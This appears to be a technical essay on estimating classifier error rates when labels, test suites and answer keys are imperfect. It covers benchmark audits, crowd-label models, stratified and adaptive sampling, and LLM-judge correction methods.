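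These percentages are lower bounds because the workers saw only examples that the model had flagged. The model would seldom have flagged a wrong label that it agreed with, and such labels hide a classifier's errors. On the mislabelled images, Northcutt and colleagues found that large networks agreed with the original labels more often than small networks did, and with the corrected labels less often. The large networks seem to have learned the systematic mistakes in the training labels. The effect on whole test sets was small, and the ranking of the networks stayed the same after correction. But on ImageNet, increasing the share of mislabelled images by 6% would have put the small network ResNet-18 ahead of the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

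Liem and Panichella looked for doubtful labels by comparing four ImageNet networks. For 2,269 of the 50,000 validation images (4.5%), none of the four had the official label among its five most probable answers. Liem and Panichella treated this as a sign that the label may be wrong. It is only a reason to check the image again, because the four networks learned from the same training data and could share a mistake.

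Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled ImageNet more thoroughly and allowed several labels for one image. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed the answers from some of the best networks that still counted as mistakes when several labels were allowed, and found that nearly half were correct. As a classifier becomes more accurate, faults in the labels account for a larger share of its recorded errors.

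### Errors in tests and answer keys

More recent audits deal with language models. Instead of class labels, they examine the programs that check a model's code or the reference answers to exam questions, which also serve as oracles and can also be wrong.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from public software projects. A model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and its solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

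In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests rejected correct solutions that differed in some detail from the original programmer's. One set of tests, for example, imported a function called get_annotation, but the problem description didn't mention this name, so a working solution that named the function something else would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.

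OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 problems, which means at least 16% of the 500 have flaws. This selection was suited to finding tests that reject good solutions, but it would miss many tests that accept bad ones. OpenAI also found that several companies' models could reproduce parts of the published solutions, which raises scores. The score could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of programming ability.

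OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

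The reviewers differed most over tests too weak to reject incomplete solutions. The engineers saw this as the most common problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Such tests make a model look better than it is. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, and if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points must come from broken tasks.

Expert authors make mistakes too. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems, written and vetted by mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%.

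Agreement among models can point to wrong answer keys, but it misses many of them. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which Yue and Vance gave twelve models from three companies 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer and the key gave another. The researchers could settle 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all 63.

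An earlier expert review had found 85 wrong keys among the questions, and the twelve models had unanimously contradicted only 34 of them, or 40%. If unanimity catches the same share of all wrong keys, the 63 confirmed cases would be part of a total of about 160, or 3% of the questions. The real number could be higher, because human reviewers are likely to overlook the same wrong keys that models tend to agree with.

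The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports a more extreme result: physicists rechecked 250 physics benchmark answers that graders had marked wrong and found only 12 genuine errors of physics. Because they started from answers marked wrong, corrections could only raise the scores. Putting an upper bound on the error rate also requires rechecking a sample of the answers marked right.

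### Asking several people

Having three people label each image and taking the majority answer triples the labelling work but greatly reduces label errors, provided the labellers err independently. If each is wrong 1% of the time, the majority in a two-class task is wrong with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

A plain majority vote gives careless and careful labellers equal weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each labeller's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. The method starts with the majority answers as provisional labels and counts how often each labeller departs from them, separately for each class. It then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to labellers with fewer apparent errors, and repeats both steps until the results stop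 changing.

Suppose two labellers who are right 70% of the time call a scan a tumour, and a third who is right 95% of the time calls it healthy. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of a tumour are

(0.7/0.3)² × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.29,

which is a probability of about 22%. The method overrules the majority.

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that, given the right answer, one labeller's error doesn't make another's more likely. Hard images violate this assumption. If snow makes 0.5% of the "80" signs in a collection look like "30" to everyone, adding labellers will not bring the label error rate for "80" signs below 0.5%. The method will even assign these wrong labels a probability close to 100%, because everyone agrees on them. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that some of their corrected labels were wrong even though all five crowdworkers had agreed on them.

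### Comparing two imperfect judges

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new test when the existing one also makes mistakes. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found that researchers can estimate the error rates of both tests by applying them to two groups of patients that differ in how common the disease is. The same calculation works when the two tests are a classifier and a radiologist.

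There are six unknowns: the share of tumours that the classifier and the radiologist each detect, the share of healthy scans that each clears, and the share of scans with a tumour in each of the two groups. For any scan, the classifier and the radiologist can both report a tumour, both report none, or disagree in either of two ways. The shares of scans with these four outcomes add up to 100% in each group, so each group supplies three independent figures, and the two groups together supply the six that the calculation needs.

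In an invented example, tumours appear in 10% of the scans at a screening centre and 50% of those at a hospital. The classifier detects 90% of tumours and clears 95% of healthy scans, while the radiologist detects 95% and clears 99%. With 10,000 scans from each place, the expected counts are:

| Classifier / radiologist | Screening centre | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour / tumour | 860 | 4,278 |
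| Tumour / healthy | 490 | 472 |
| Healthy / tumour | 180 | 522 |
| Healthy / healthy | 8,470 | 4,728 |

An assessor who knows only this table can solve the six equations and recover all six percentages, apart from rounding. A second solution swaps "tumour" and "healthy", but she can rule it out if she assumes that both judges do better than chance.

Hui and Walter's method also requires independent errors. Suppose the classifier also misses every tumour that the radiologist misses, but their individual accuracies are unchanged. The same calculation now estimates that the classifier detects about 95% of tumours and the radiologist 100%. The 5% of tumours that both miss look like healthy scans in the table, so the calculation counts them as healthy. The classifier's estimated rate of missed tumours is about half the true rate.

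The accuracies must also be the same in both groups, which is doubtful here because tumours in hospital patients are often larger and easier to see than those found by screening. Two judges and two groups provide only enough figures to make the estimates, with none left to test either assumption. A third judge or group would provide some.

### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes events reveal the right answer later. A borrower repays a loan or defaults, and a suspected tumour grows or doesn't. For a car approaching a road sign, the delay can be a few seconds, because a sign that is unreadable at 100 metres may be clear at ten. Such outcomes take little effort to collect and don't depend on a labeller's opinion of the original input.

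People act on a classifier's answers, and their actions determine which outcomes anyone sees. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. In the screening programme with 10,000 scans and 100 tumours, the classifier found 90 tumours, missed ten and raised 198 false alarms. If only patients with an alarm have a biopsy, the hospital will learn about the 90 tumours and the 198 false alarms, but not about the ten missed tumours. If five of those ten patients return with symptoms within a year, the hospital will calculate that the classifier misses 5 tumours in 95, or about 5%, when the true figure is 10%.

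Taking biopsies from a random sample of the patients the classifier did not flag would remove this bias, but few of them would have a tumour, and the procedure would be hard to justify for healthy people. A bank could similarly approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Outcomes that take a year to arrive also show how the classifier performed a year ago, on the inputs it received then. Waiting doesn't help with inputs that stay hard to label, such as a sign covered in snow, which may be as unreadable at ten metres as at 100.

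### Comparing related inputs

A tester can sometimes tell that two answers can't both be right without knowing either correct answer. For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can run a sine program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 and check that the results agree, because sin x = sin(π − x) for every x. Software engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

For the road-sign classifier, one relation could be that darkening an image slightly does not change the sign. Suppose the assessor takes 1,000 unlabelled images, darkens each one, and finds that the classifier gives different answers to the two versions of 12 images. In each of these pairs at least one answer is wrong, so

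e + e′ ≥ 12/1,000 = 1.2%,

where e is the error rate on the original images and e′ the rate on the darkened ones. At least one of the two rates must be 0.6% or more. But the assessor can't tell which, and all 12 errors could be on darkened images that no camera would produce.

The relation puts no upper limit on the error rate, because a classifier that gives every image the same answer would satisfy it. Relations that require the answer to change would catch such a classifier. For example, the mirror image of a "turn left" arrow is a "turn right" arrow, so a classifier that gives both the same answer is wrong about at least one. Even with many relations, an assessor detects only the errors that violate one of them.

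She also has to be sure that the relation is true. Darkening a night image may hide the sign, and the mirror image of "30" is not a road sign. Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate* that testers of image classifiers usually start from images that already have labels and assume that the altered versions keep them. This produces more test images but doesn't provide labels for images that lack them.

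### Programs that stand in for an oracle

Guerriero and colleagues built a program, which they call an oracle surrogate, that judges whether a classifier's answer to an unlabelled image is right. It checks the answer against rules from three sources and reports a failure if the answer breaks any of them. People write the first set from what they know about the situation, for example that a camera pointed at a garden won't photograph an aeroplane on the ground. One algorithm derives the second set from the training images, and another derives the third from patterns in the probabilities the classifier assigns to its answers.

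In an early version from 2020, Guerriero tested the idea on a network that read handwritten digits with an error rate of about 4%. The surrogate gave an estimate of 7.7%. A majority vote among three networks gave 1.4%, which was too low because the networks had learned from the same images and often made the same mistakes. Guerriero prefers the surrogate because underestimating reliability is better than overestimating it. That is reasonable for a safety claim, but the method isn't guaranteed to always underestimate reliability.

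The 2023 version did better. Guerriero and colleagues tried it on twelve networks and four collections of images. On one of the digit networks, which had an error rate of about 3.5%, it detected 78.4% of the wrong answers and raised false alarms on 0.75% of the right ones. If a surrogate detects a share s of the errors and raises false alarms on a share f of the right answers, it will estimate the error rate as

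s·e + f·(1 − e).

For this network the result is 3.5%, which is almost exactly right, but only because the missed errors and false alarms happen to cancel out. The table shows what the surrogate would estimate for other error rates if s and f stayed the same.

| True error rate | Surrogate's estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.83% |
| 0.66% | 1.26% |
| 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 8.5% |

For a very reliable classifier, most of the surrogate's alarms would be false, as would most of SelfChecker's. If the classifier became much worse, the surrogate would also understate the decline. An assessor could correct the estimate if she knew s and f, but she needs some human labels to measure them.

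The hand-written rules contributed most of the detections on digits. Guerriero and colleagues imagined that people enter digits through three forms, one for 0, 3, 6, 8 and 9, one for 1, 4 and 7, and one for 2 and 5. The surrogate could then reject any answer that didn't belong to the form. The form thus gave the surrogate part of the right answer in advance, which few real applications would do. Without these rules, the surrogate detected only 13% of the errors on digits. On the three collections of photographs, where the networks were much less accurate, the automatic rules alone detected between 58% and 72% of the errors, but with many more false alarms.

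The automatic rules also stop working if the meaning of the labels changes. In *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) simulated this by swapping the labels 2 and 7 in the data a digit-recognition network received in use. The network's real accuracy fell from 86% to 70%. SelfChecker, which compares a network's inner layers with its final answer, still estimated 86.8%, because nothing inside the network had changed. A surrogate with the hand-written rules estimated 67.8%, and this drop triggered a round of human labelling.

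The rules could detect the swap because 2 and 7 belonged to different forms. In the other 2023 study, Guerriero and colleagues also swapped 6 and 8, which shared a form, and the surrogate then did as badly as SelfChecker. So the surrogate can detect a change of meaning only if the change breaks a rule somebody has written.

Guerriero and colleagues call these swaps label shift, a term that usually refers to a change in how often each class occurs. They did not test such a change, but it can also bias a surrogate's estimate of the error rate. Suppose the surrogate raises false alarms on 0.5% of correctly classified 1s and 3% of correctly classified 8s. If 90% of the digits are 1s and the rest are 8s, its false-alarm rate is 0.75%. If the two become equally common, the false-alarm rate rises to 1.75%, and the estimated error rate rises by about a percentage point, although the classifier classifies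 each digit as well as before.

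## Estimating the error rate from few labels

A program can judge any number of answers, but an assessor needs labels from people to find out how often the program is wrong, and some labels are expensive. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that wants to know how well a purchased classifier works on its own patients. The hospital can collect plenty of scans, but it may need a biopsy to find out whether a scan shows a malignant tumour.

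In such cases the assessor has an operational dataset of N unlabelled inputs, an oracle she trusts and a budget for n labels, with n much smaller than N. She has to decide which inputs to label and how to estimate the error rate from those labels. Her method should be unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average the true rate over many repetitions. It should also have a small standard error, which measures how far a single estimate typically falls from that average.

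### Random and stratified samples

Simple random sampling gives every input the same chance of selection, and the estimated error rate is the share of sampled inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true error rate and n is the number of labels. For the road-sign classifier, with a pmi of 0.66% and 3,000 labels, the standard error is 0.148 percentage points.

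If she labels 3,000 of only 10,000 recorded images, without repeats, the finite population correction lowers the standard error from 0.148 to 0.124 points. The lower value applies only to the error rate on those 10,000 images. For the error rate on future images, the standard error is still 0.148 points because she has only 3,000 results.

A random sample of 3,000 contains about 2,400 day images, which supply two or three errors, and about 60 snow images, which supply twelve. In stratified sampling, the assessor decides how many images to label in each condition and weights the error rates by the conditions' shares, as with the balanced test set earlier. The standard error is smallest if each condition's number of labels is proportional to

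w√(e(1 − e)),

where w is its share of the inputs and e its error rate. Statisticians call this the Neyman allocation.

| Plan for 3,000 labels | Day | Night | Snow | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 2,400 | about 540 | about 60 | 0.148 |
| Stratified, in proportion to use | 2,400 | 540 | 60 | 0.139 |
| Stratified, equal numbers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.101 |
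| Stratified, best allocation | 1,482 | 1,049 | 469 | 0.093 |

With the best allocation, 1,200 labels give the same standard error as 3,000 labels chosen at random. To use this allocation, the assessor must know the condition of every image in the dataset, or at least each condition's share of the images. She also needs the error rates, which she is trying to measure.

A rough guess at the error rates is often good enough. If she believes that the classifier does as well in snow as at night, she will label only 132 snow images, and the standard error will be 0.107 points. Underestimating the error rate of a large stratum does more damage. If she believes that the classifier misreads only one day image in 100,000, she will label 267 of them, and the standard error will be 0.162 points, worse than for a random sample. About three times in four, those 267 images will contain no errors, and her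 estimate will leave out the day errors. Otherwise, a single error among them will add 0.3 points to her estimate.

The best allocation for estimating an error rate is also not the best for showing that the rate is very low. If she chooses the 3,000 images in proportion to use and the classifier gets them all right, she can claim with 95% confidence that the pmi is below 0.10%. With the allocation in the last row of the table, the bound rises to 0.16%, because only 1,482 images represent the 80% of use that happens by day.

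### Giving each input its own chance

An assessor can also do without strata and give each input its own probability of selection. For example, she could make it proportional to 1 minus the classifier's confidence, so that she labels doubtful answers more often. She then has to correct for having picked so many doubtful answers. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator does this by counting each error in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

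estimate = (1/n) Σ zᵢ/(Nπᵢ).

Here zᵢ is 1 if the classifier got input i wrong and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability of picking that input on each draw. If every input has the same probability, 1/N, each error counts once. An error on an input with twenty times that probability counts as one twentieth of an error.

The estimate is unbiased because each input's weight cancels its probability of selection. On each draw, input i is selected with probability πᵢ and, if selected, contributes zᵢ/(Nπᵢ), so its average contribution is zᵢ/N. Adding these averages over the dataset gives the error rate. The estimate is unbiased even if the confidence values are inaccurate, as long as every misclassified input has some chance of selection.

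The sampling rates affect the standard error, but finding more errors does not always reduce it. Suppose the assessor knows the error rate in each condition and picks road-sign images in proportion to it. She will find about 370 errors among 3,000 labeled images, compared with about 20 in a simple random sample. The standard error will still be 0.148 percentage points, the same as for that sample, because she labels so few day images that each day error counts as 6.6 errors. If she picks images in proportion to the square root of the error rate, she will find only about 115 errors, but the standard error will fall to 0.095 points.

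A single error on a high-confidence input can badly distort an estimate of this kind. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 images, and 1 minus the confidence averages 0.02. An image with a confidence of 99.9% then has one twentieth of the average chance of selection, so an error on it counts as 20 errors. In a sample of 200, it raises the estimated error rate by ten percentage points. If the dataset contains 20 such errors, 98% of samples will miss them all, and their estimates will be too low by 0.2 points on average. Nearly all the other samples will include one and give estimates about ten points too high. The estimates are right on average across all samples only because these rare, large overestimates offset the common, small underestimates.

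### Samples that resemble the dataset

Li and colleagues first tried stratifying by confidence. They put the 80% of images with the highest confidence in one stratum, the next 10% in a second and the last 10% in a third, and gave these strata 20%, 40% and 40% of the labels, respectively. On three networks that read handwritten digits, this cut the variance (the square of the standard error) to between 20% and 38% of its value for a random sample.

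They then trained networks on data in which they had swapped two labels, for instance marking every 8 as a 0 and every 0 as an 8. On correctly labelled digits, the variance was now 2.9 to 3.8 times that of a random sample. A network trained this way misreads an 8 with high confidence, so many of its errors fall in the stratum that gets few labels. If confidence were unrelated to the errors, the variance for this allocation would be 3.25 times that of a random sample, so the networks' confidence was about as useful as a random number. An assessor can't rule this out in advance, because she is testing the classifier partly to find out whether it suits its new surroundings.

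Their own method, cross-entropy sampling, looks instead at the classifier's last inner layer. It divides the output range of each neuron in that layer into 20 sections and records what share of the dataset falls in each. It begins with 30 random images, then draws 300 random groups of five and adds the group that brings the sample's shares closest to those of the dataset. It repeats this until the budget runs out. Closeness here means a low cross-entropy,

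−Σ P(s) log Q(s),

averaged over the neurons, where P(s) is the share of the dataset in section s and Q(s) the share of the sample. The estimate is simply the share of errors in the sample.

Li and colleagues ran 20 experiments with digit readers, ImageNet classifiers and networks that steer a car, using samples of up to 180 labels. The method's estimates had between 0.375 and 0.708 times the variance of estimates from random samples, so it needed roughly half as many labels. It also worked for the networks trained on swapped labels. It saved the fewest labels, about 30%, on the most accurate classifier, which got 98.7% of digits right. It may save even less for a classifier with a pmi of 0.66%, which would misclassify only about one image in a sample of 180.

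They call the estimate unbiased, but this holds only if the sample's distribution over the neurons' outputs matches the dataset's. A few hundred images can't match it exactly in so many dimensions, and nobody can correct for the difference because the method doesn't record each image's chance of selection. The variances they measured are average squared errors, which include any bias, so the method did save labels at these sample sizes. Bias is a greater risk with larger samples, because random error shrinks as labels are added but bias may not.

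### Looking for errors while estimating their rate

Developers want to see a classifier's errors so that they can correct them, but a sample that resembles the dataset contains few. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) introduces DeepEST, a method that searches for errors and adjusts the estimate to account for the search. Each image has a score for how suspicious it looks, for example because the classifier's confidence is low. DeepEST picks images at random until the sample contains one whose score passes a threshold. After that, 80% of its choices favour suspicious images and the other 20% are random.

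At each step, DeepEST adds the errors already found to a Hansen–Hurwitz estimate of how many remain, and at the end it averages these totals. Because it makes a fifth of its choices at random, no error can count for more than about five errors in a simple random sample. With 200 labels, an error the classifier made with high confidence therefore raises the estimated error rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. If DeepEST chose inputs by confidence alone, the same error could raise it by ten.

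Guerriero and colleagues repeated each test 30 times with 200 labels. The table compares two versions of DeepEST with a simple random sample. One version uses the classifier's confidence, and the other combines that confidence with a measure of how far an image is from the training images. A relative precision of 2 means the average squared error was half that of a simple random sample.

| Network and images | True error rate | Errors found: random / confidence / combined | Relative precision, confidence | Relative precision, combined |
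|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, MNIST | 0.95% | 2 / 45 / 12 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 1.32% | 3 / 65 / 24 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 19.3% | 38 / 106 / 71 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 13 / 85 / 25 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 57 / 131 / 109 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The confidence version found the most errors but gave a less precise estimate than random sampling every time. The combined version was much more precise than random sampling on three networks and less precise on two. With 30 repetitions, ratios between about one half and two can easily arise by chance, which could explain its two losses but not its gains on the two digit networks. Those gains matter because these networks, with error rates near 1%, are the most like a classifier that somebody might want to rely on.

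Elaborate sampling designs did less well in a larger comparison. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) tested eight designs on nine image classifiers and two steering networks, with budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels. The designs included simple random sampling, cross-entropy sampling, DeepEST, a stratified design with ten groups, and several that select images with unequal probabilities. With 200 labels, most were about equally precise. DeepEST was usually less precise than the rest, but the comparison left out the combined version that had done best in 2021.

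The other weak design picked a group of images with probability proportional to the group's total suspicion, then picked an image at random within the group. Its estimates jumped whenever the sample included an error the classifier had made with high confidence, as in the example of the 10,000 images. For one digit network, its estimates were more accurate with 50 labels than with any larger number.

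Simple random sampling was the only design that had its lowest error at the largest budget for all eleven networks. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, with confidence as the guide, it was significantly better than five of the seven alternatives and about level with the stratified design. For one of those classifiers, cross-entropy sampling gave worse estimates with 800 labels than with 50, as one would expect if the method were biased, although 30 repetitions can't prove that it is.

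The choice of classifiers partly explains these results. The nine image classifiers had error rates between 5% and 43%, which leaves little room for stratifying to help. An input's contribution to the uncertainty depends on √(e(1 − e)), where e is the error rate. This is 0.4 when e is 20% and 0.5 when e is 50%, so the best allocation is close to proportional. In the road-sign example, by contrast, the same quantity is nearly thirteen times as large for snow as for day.

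The designs differed far more in how many errors they found. Among 200 digit images, a random sample contained about 15 errors, while the stratified design found 38, selection in proportion to 1 minus the confidence found 70, and DeepEST found 80. The stratified design is a good default for an assessor who only wants the error rate, since it ranked among the three most precise designs in 22 of the 24 comparisons by Guerriero and colleagues. If the developers will also use the errors for retraining, selection by confidence may be worth some loss of precision.

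### Choosing the next label from the last ones

DeepEST chooses each image partly based on those it has already picked. Machine-learning researchers call methods that use earlier results to choose the next input to label "active testing". Some of these methods train a second model on the labels collected so far to predict where the remaining errors are. One DeepSample design takes each new label from the group that is expected to reduce the variance most, and it ranked first by average squared error for image classifiers.

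A simple version would suit the road-sign assessor, who needs the error rates to find the best allocation but doesn't know them. She can label 100 images from each condition and use the results to divide the remaining 2,700 labels. A typical outcome is no errors by day, one at night and 20 in snow. If she took the absence of daytime errors literally, she would label no more day images. She can avoid this by adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct answer to each condition. The formula then gives about 2,110 labels in total to day, 670 to night and 220 to snow. The standard error is about 0.104 points, close to the 0.093 she would have had if she had known the error rates from the start.

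Choosing this way can introduce a bias if she pools all the labels from a condition. If the first 100 images happen to contain unusually many errors, she labels more images from that condition, and the new labels bring the estimate back down toward the true rate. If the first 100 contain unusually few errors, she labels fewer additional images, so the low estimate is corrected less. The pooled error rate is therefore slightly too low on average, which makes the classifier look safer than it is. She can remove the bias by using the first 100 images only for planning, or by weighting each label by its chance of selection at that moment, as DeepEST does.

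An assessor can also use results to decide when to label. When Guerriero and colleagues swapped the digits 2 and 7 in a simulation, a drop in the surrogate's estimate triggered DeepEST. It selected 500 of 1,000 images for labelling and estimated the accuracy at 71.3%, while the true accuracy was 70.0%. After three rounds of labelling and retraining, the measured accuracy was 88.8%.

### Letting a model judge everything

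The assessor can use easily obtained information, such as confidence, in the estimate itself as well as to choose which inputs to label. People often have language models judge the answers of other models, because a model can assess 100,000 answers for much less than people would charge. But such judges are biased, for example towards longer answers and towards their own answers.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, measures this bias on a small sample and subtracts it. Let z be 1 if an answer is really wrong and z̃ be 1 if the judge calls it wrong. The judge assesses N answers alone, and both the judge and people assess another n. The estimated error rate is

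(1/N) Σ z̃ + (1/n) Σ (z − z̃),

with the first sum over the N answers and the second over the n.

Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong. An automated judge flags 60% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, so it flags 7.8% of 100,000 answers. People then check another 1,000 answers and find 100 wrong ones. The judge missed 40 of these and flagged 18 right answers, so the correction is (40 − 18)/1,000, or 2.2 percentage points. Adding this to 7.8% gives an estimated error rate of 10%. In practice the estimate would vary by chance, with a standard error of 0.76 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give a standard error of 0.95 points, and it would take about 1,550 labels to reduce that to 0.76.

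Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain how to improve this by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the one from human labels alone. Both are unbiased, so the average is too. The best weight for the corrected estimate is

λ = Cov(z, z̃) / [(1 + n/N) Var(z̃)],

which is about 0.72 here and makes the 1,000 labels worth about 1,700. A useless judge gets a weight of zero, so with the right weight the result is never less precise than human labels alone. Without the weight it can be, because a poor judge's mistakes add noise to the correction. The assessor has to estimate λ from her labels, and if those contain only two or three errors, neither the weight nor the correction will be dependable.

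She may also want separate error rates for subgroups, each with few labels, and then has to choose between the judge's figure, the human one and a mixture of the two. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that a score that rates such estimates against the same human labels can be biased, overstating the accuracy of the estimate from human labels alone and understating the accuracy of one that uses no labels.

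### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues also worked out the most that a judge can contribute. They assume that people and the judge both score each answer as simply right or wrong, that people label a random sample in which every answer has the same chance of selection, and that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the answers. Under these conditions no method beats the weighted one above, and n labels are worth at most

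n / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Judging more answers can't raise this limit.

They then consider a judge that is right no more often than the model it evaluates. Let A be the share of answers that the judge scores correctly and b the share that the model gets right. If 0.5 ≤ A ≤ b, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. For a classifier with two classes, A is the judge's own accuracy at the task.

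A judge that approves every answer is right whenever the model is, so its A equals b. A judge with A ≤ b therefore scores no more answers correctly than one that approves everything. This standard is hard to beat when the classifier is very reliable. A judge of the road-sign classifier would have to be right on more than 99.34% of images before it could more than double the value of the labels. If the judge made a tenth as many mistakes as the classifier, Dorner and colleagues' limit would rise from 2 to 20.

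High agreement with people is therefore a poor reason to trust a judge. Suppose a model gets 1% of answers wrong and the judge flags a random 1% as wrong. The judge's verdicts are then correct 98% of the time, and the share it flags matches the true error rate. But the flags are unrelated to the actual errors, so they don't reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate that rate. High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of models. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a two-class classifier judges several others, each of which gets right everything the judge does and more, the judge will rank them in reverse order of accuracy.

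In the experiments, the savings mostly stayed below the limit of a factor of two, even for some models weaker than the judge. On MMLU, right-or-wrong verdicts from strong models more than doubled the value of the labels only when the model being evaluated was Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker than the judges. On MT-Bench, where experts compare pairs of chatbot answers, the savings with GPT-4 as judge came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models people use.

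The limit does not apply to some tasks because checking an answer is much easier than producing it, so a weak judge can still be right more often than the model. An assessor can also learn more from a judge by assuming more about it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the judge's rates of true and false positives in the estimate. In the chatbot example, suppose she knows only that the judge catches between 55% and 65% of wrong answers and objects to between 1% and 3% of right ones. The reported 7.8% then implies a true error rate between 7.7% and 12.6%, without any new labels. But she needs earlier evidence for those ranges, and that evidence must also apply to the new model.

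*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses several imperfect judges instead of trusted labels. It assumes that the judges' errors are independent after accounting for features of each task, such as its difficulty. This assumption is weaker than the plain independence that Hui and Walter needed for their two diagnostic tests, but it still fails if the judges share a weakness that those features don't capture, as language models trained on similar texts may well do.

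The remaining way around the limit is to stop giving every answer the same chance of being selected for labelling. Dorner and colleagues write "no debiasing method" in their abstract, but their proof covers only uniform samples, as they acknowledge in their discussion. They report that combining stratified sampling with a judge's verdicts rarely gains more than a factor of two over stratified sampling alone. Stratified sampling can itself gain much more if the assessor uses the verdicts to form the strata. Suppose a model gets 1% of answers wrong, and the judge catches 90% of these and objects to 1% of the right ones. The judge is right slightly less often than the model, and with a uniform sample it makes each label worth about 1.7 labels used without a judge. If people instead check 500 of the answers the judge objected to and 500 of the others, each label is worth about 4.6 labels from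 a uniform sample without a judge.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from errors the judge missed. Only about one in 1,000 of the answers it approved is wrong, so a sample of 500 will usually contain none or one. If it contains none, the assessor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.6% of the approved answers are wrong, a bound about six times the true rate.

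## A full assessment worked through: cells, profile and robustness

The sampling methods in the previous section get one test result from each label. The cell-based method that Zhao and colleagues proposed and Dong and colleagues extended is meant to get many. If inputs very close to a labelled one have the same correct label, a computer can generate any number of these neighbours and check the classifier on them without anyone labelling them. Evidence of robustness could then support a claim about reliability.

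### Dividing the unit square

Both papers demonstrate the method on a game from Siemens Mobility's *AI Dependability Assessment Student’s Challenge*. An assessor chooses a region of the unit square and a probability distribution, then draws random points and labels them. A classifier learns from such points, and the aim is to find an upper bound on its probability of misclassification. Siemens Mobility lists the ways in which the game is simpler than practice: the labels are all correct, the points are independent, the distribution stays the same and the two classes are separable. The game is a good test of a method because the assessor knows the correct label for every point. The published code, *ReAsDL*, uses random forests, which are classifiers that combine the votes of many decision trees.

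Dong and colleagues divide the square into 250 by 250 cells, each 0.004 wide, and treat every cell as a stratum. The pmi is then Σ wᵢeᵢ, the same weighted sum as for day, night and snow images, but with 62,500 terms. Here wᵢ is the probability that the next point falls in cell i, and eᵢ is the classifier's error rate there.

To find wᵢ, they use kernel density estimation with a bandwidth of 0.2 and multiply the density at the cell's centre by the cell's area, 0.000016. They resample the data and repeat the calculation to see how much wᵢ varies. To find eᵢ, they generate n random points in the cell and take the fraction for which the classifier's answer differs from the cell's label. The variance of this estimate is eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)/(n − 1). For example, a cell with a density of 2 has a wᵢ of 0.0032%. If the classifier gets 5 of 100 random points in it wrong, the cell adds 0.00016% to the pmi.

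The estimates for all cells combine into

mean = Σ E(wᵢ)E(eᵢ),

variance = Σ [E(eᵢ)² Var(wᵢ) + E(wᵢ)² Var(eᵢ) + Var(wᵢ)Var(eᵢ)],

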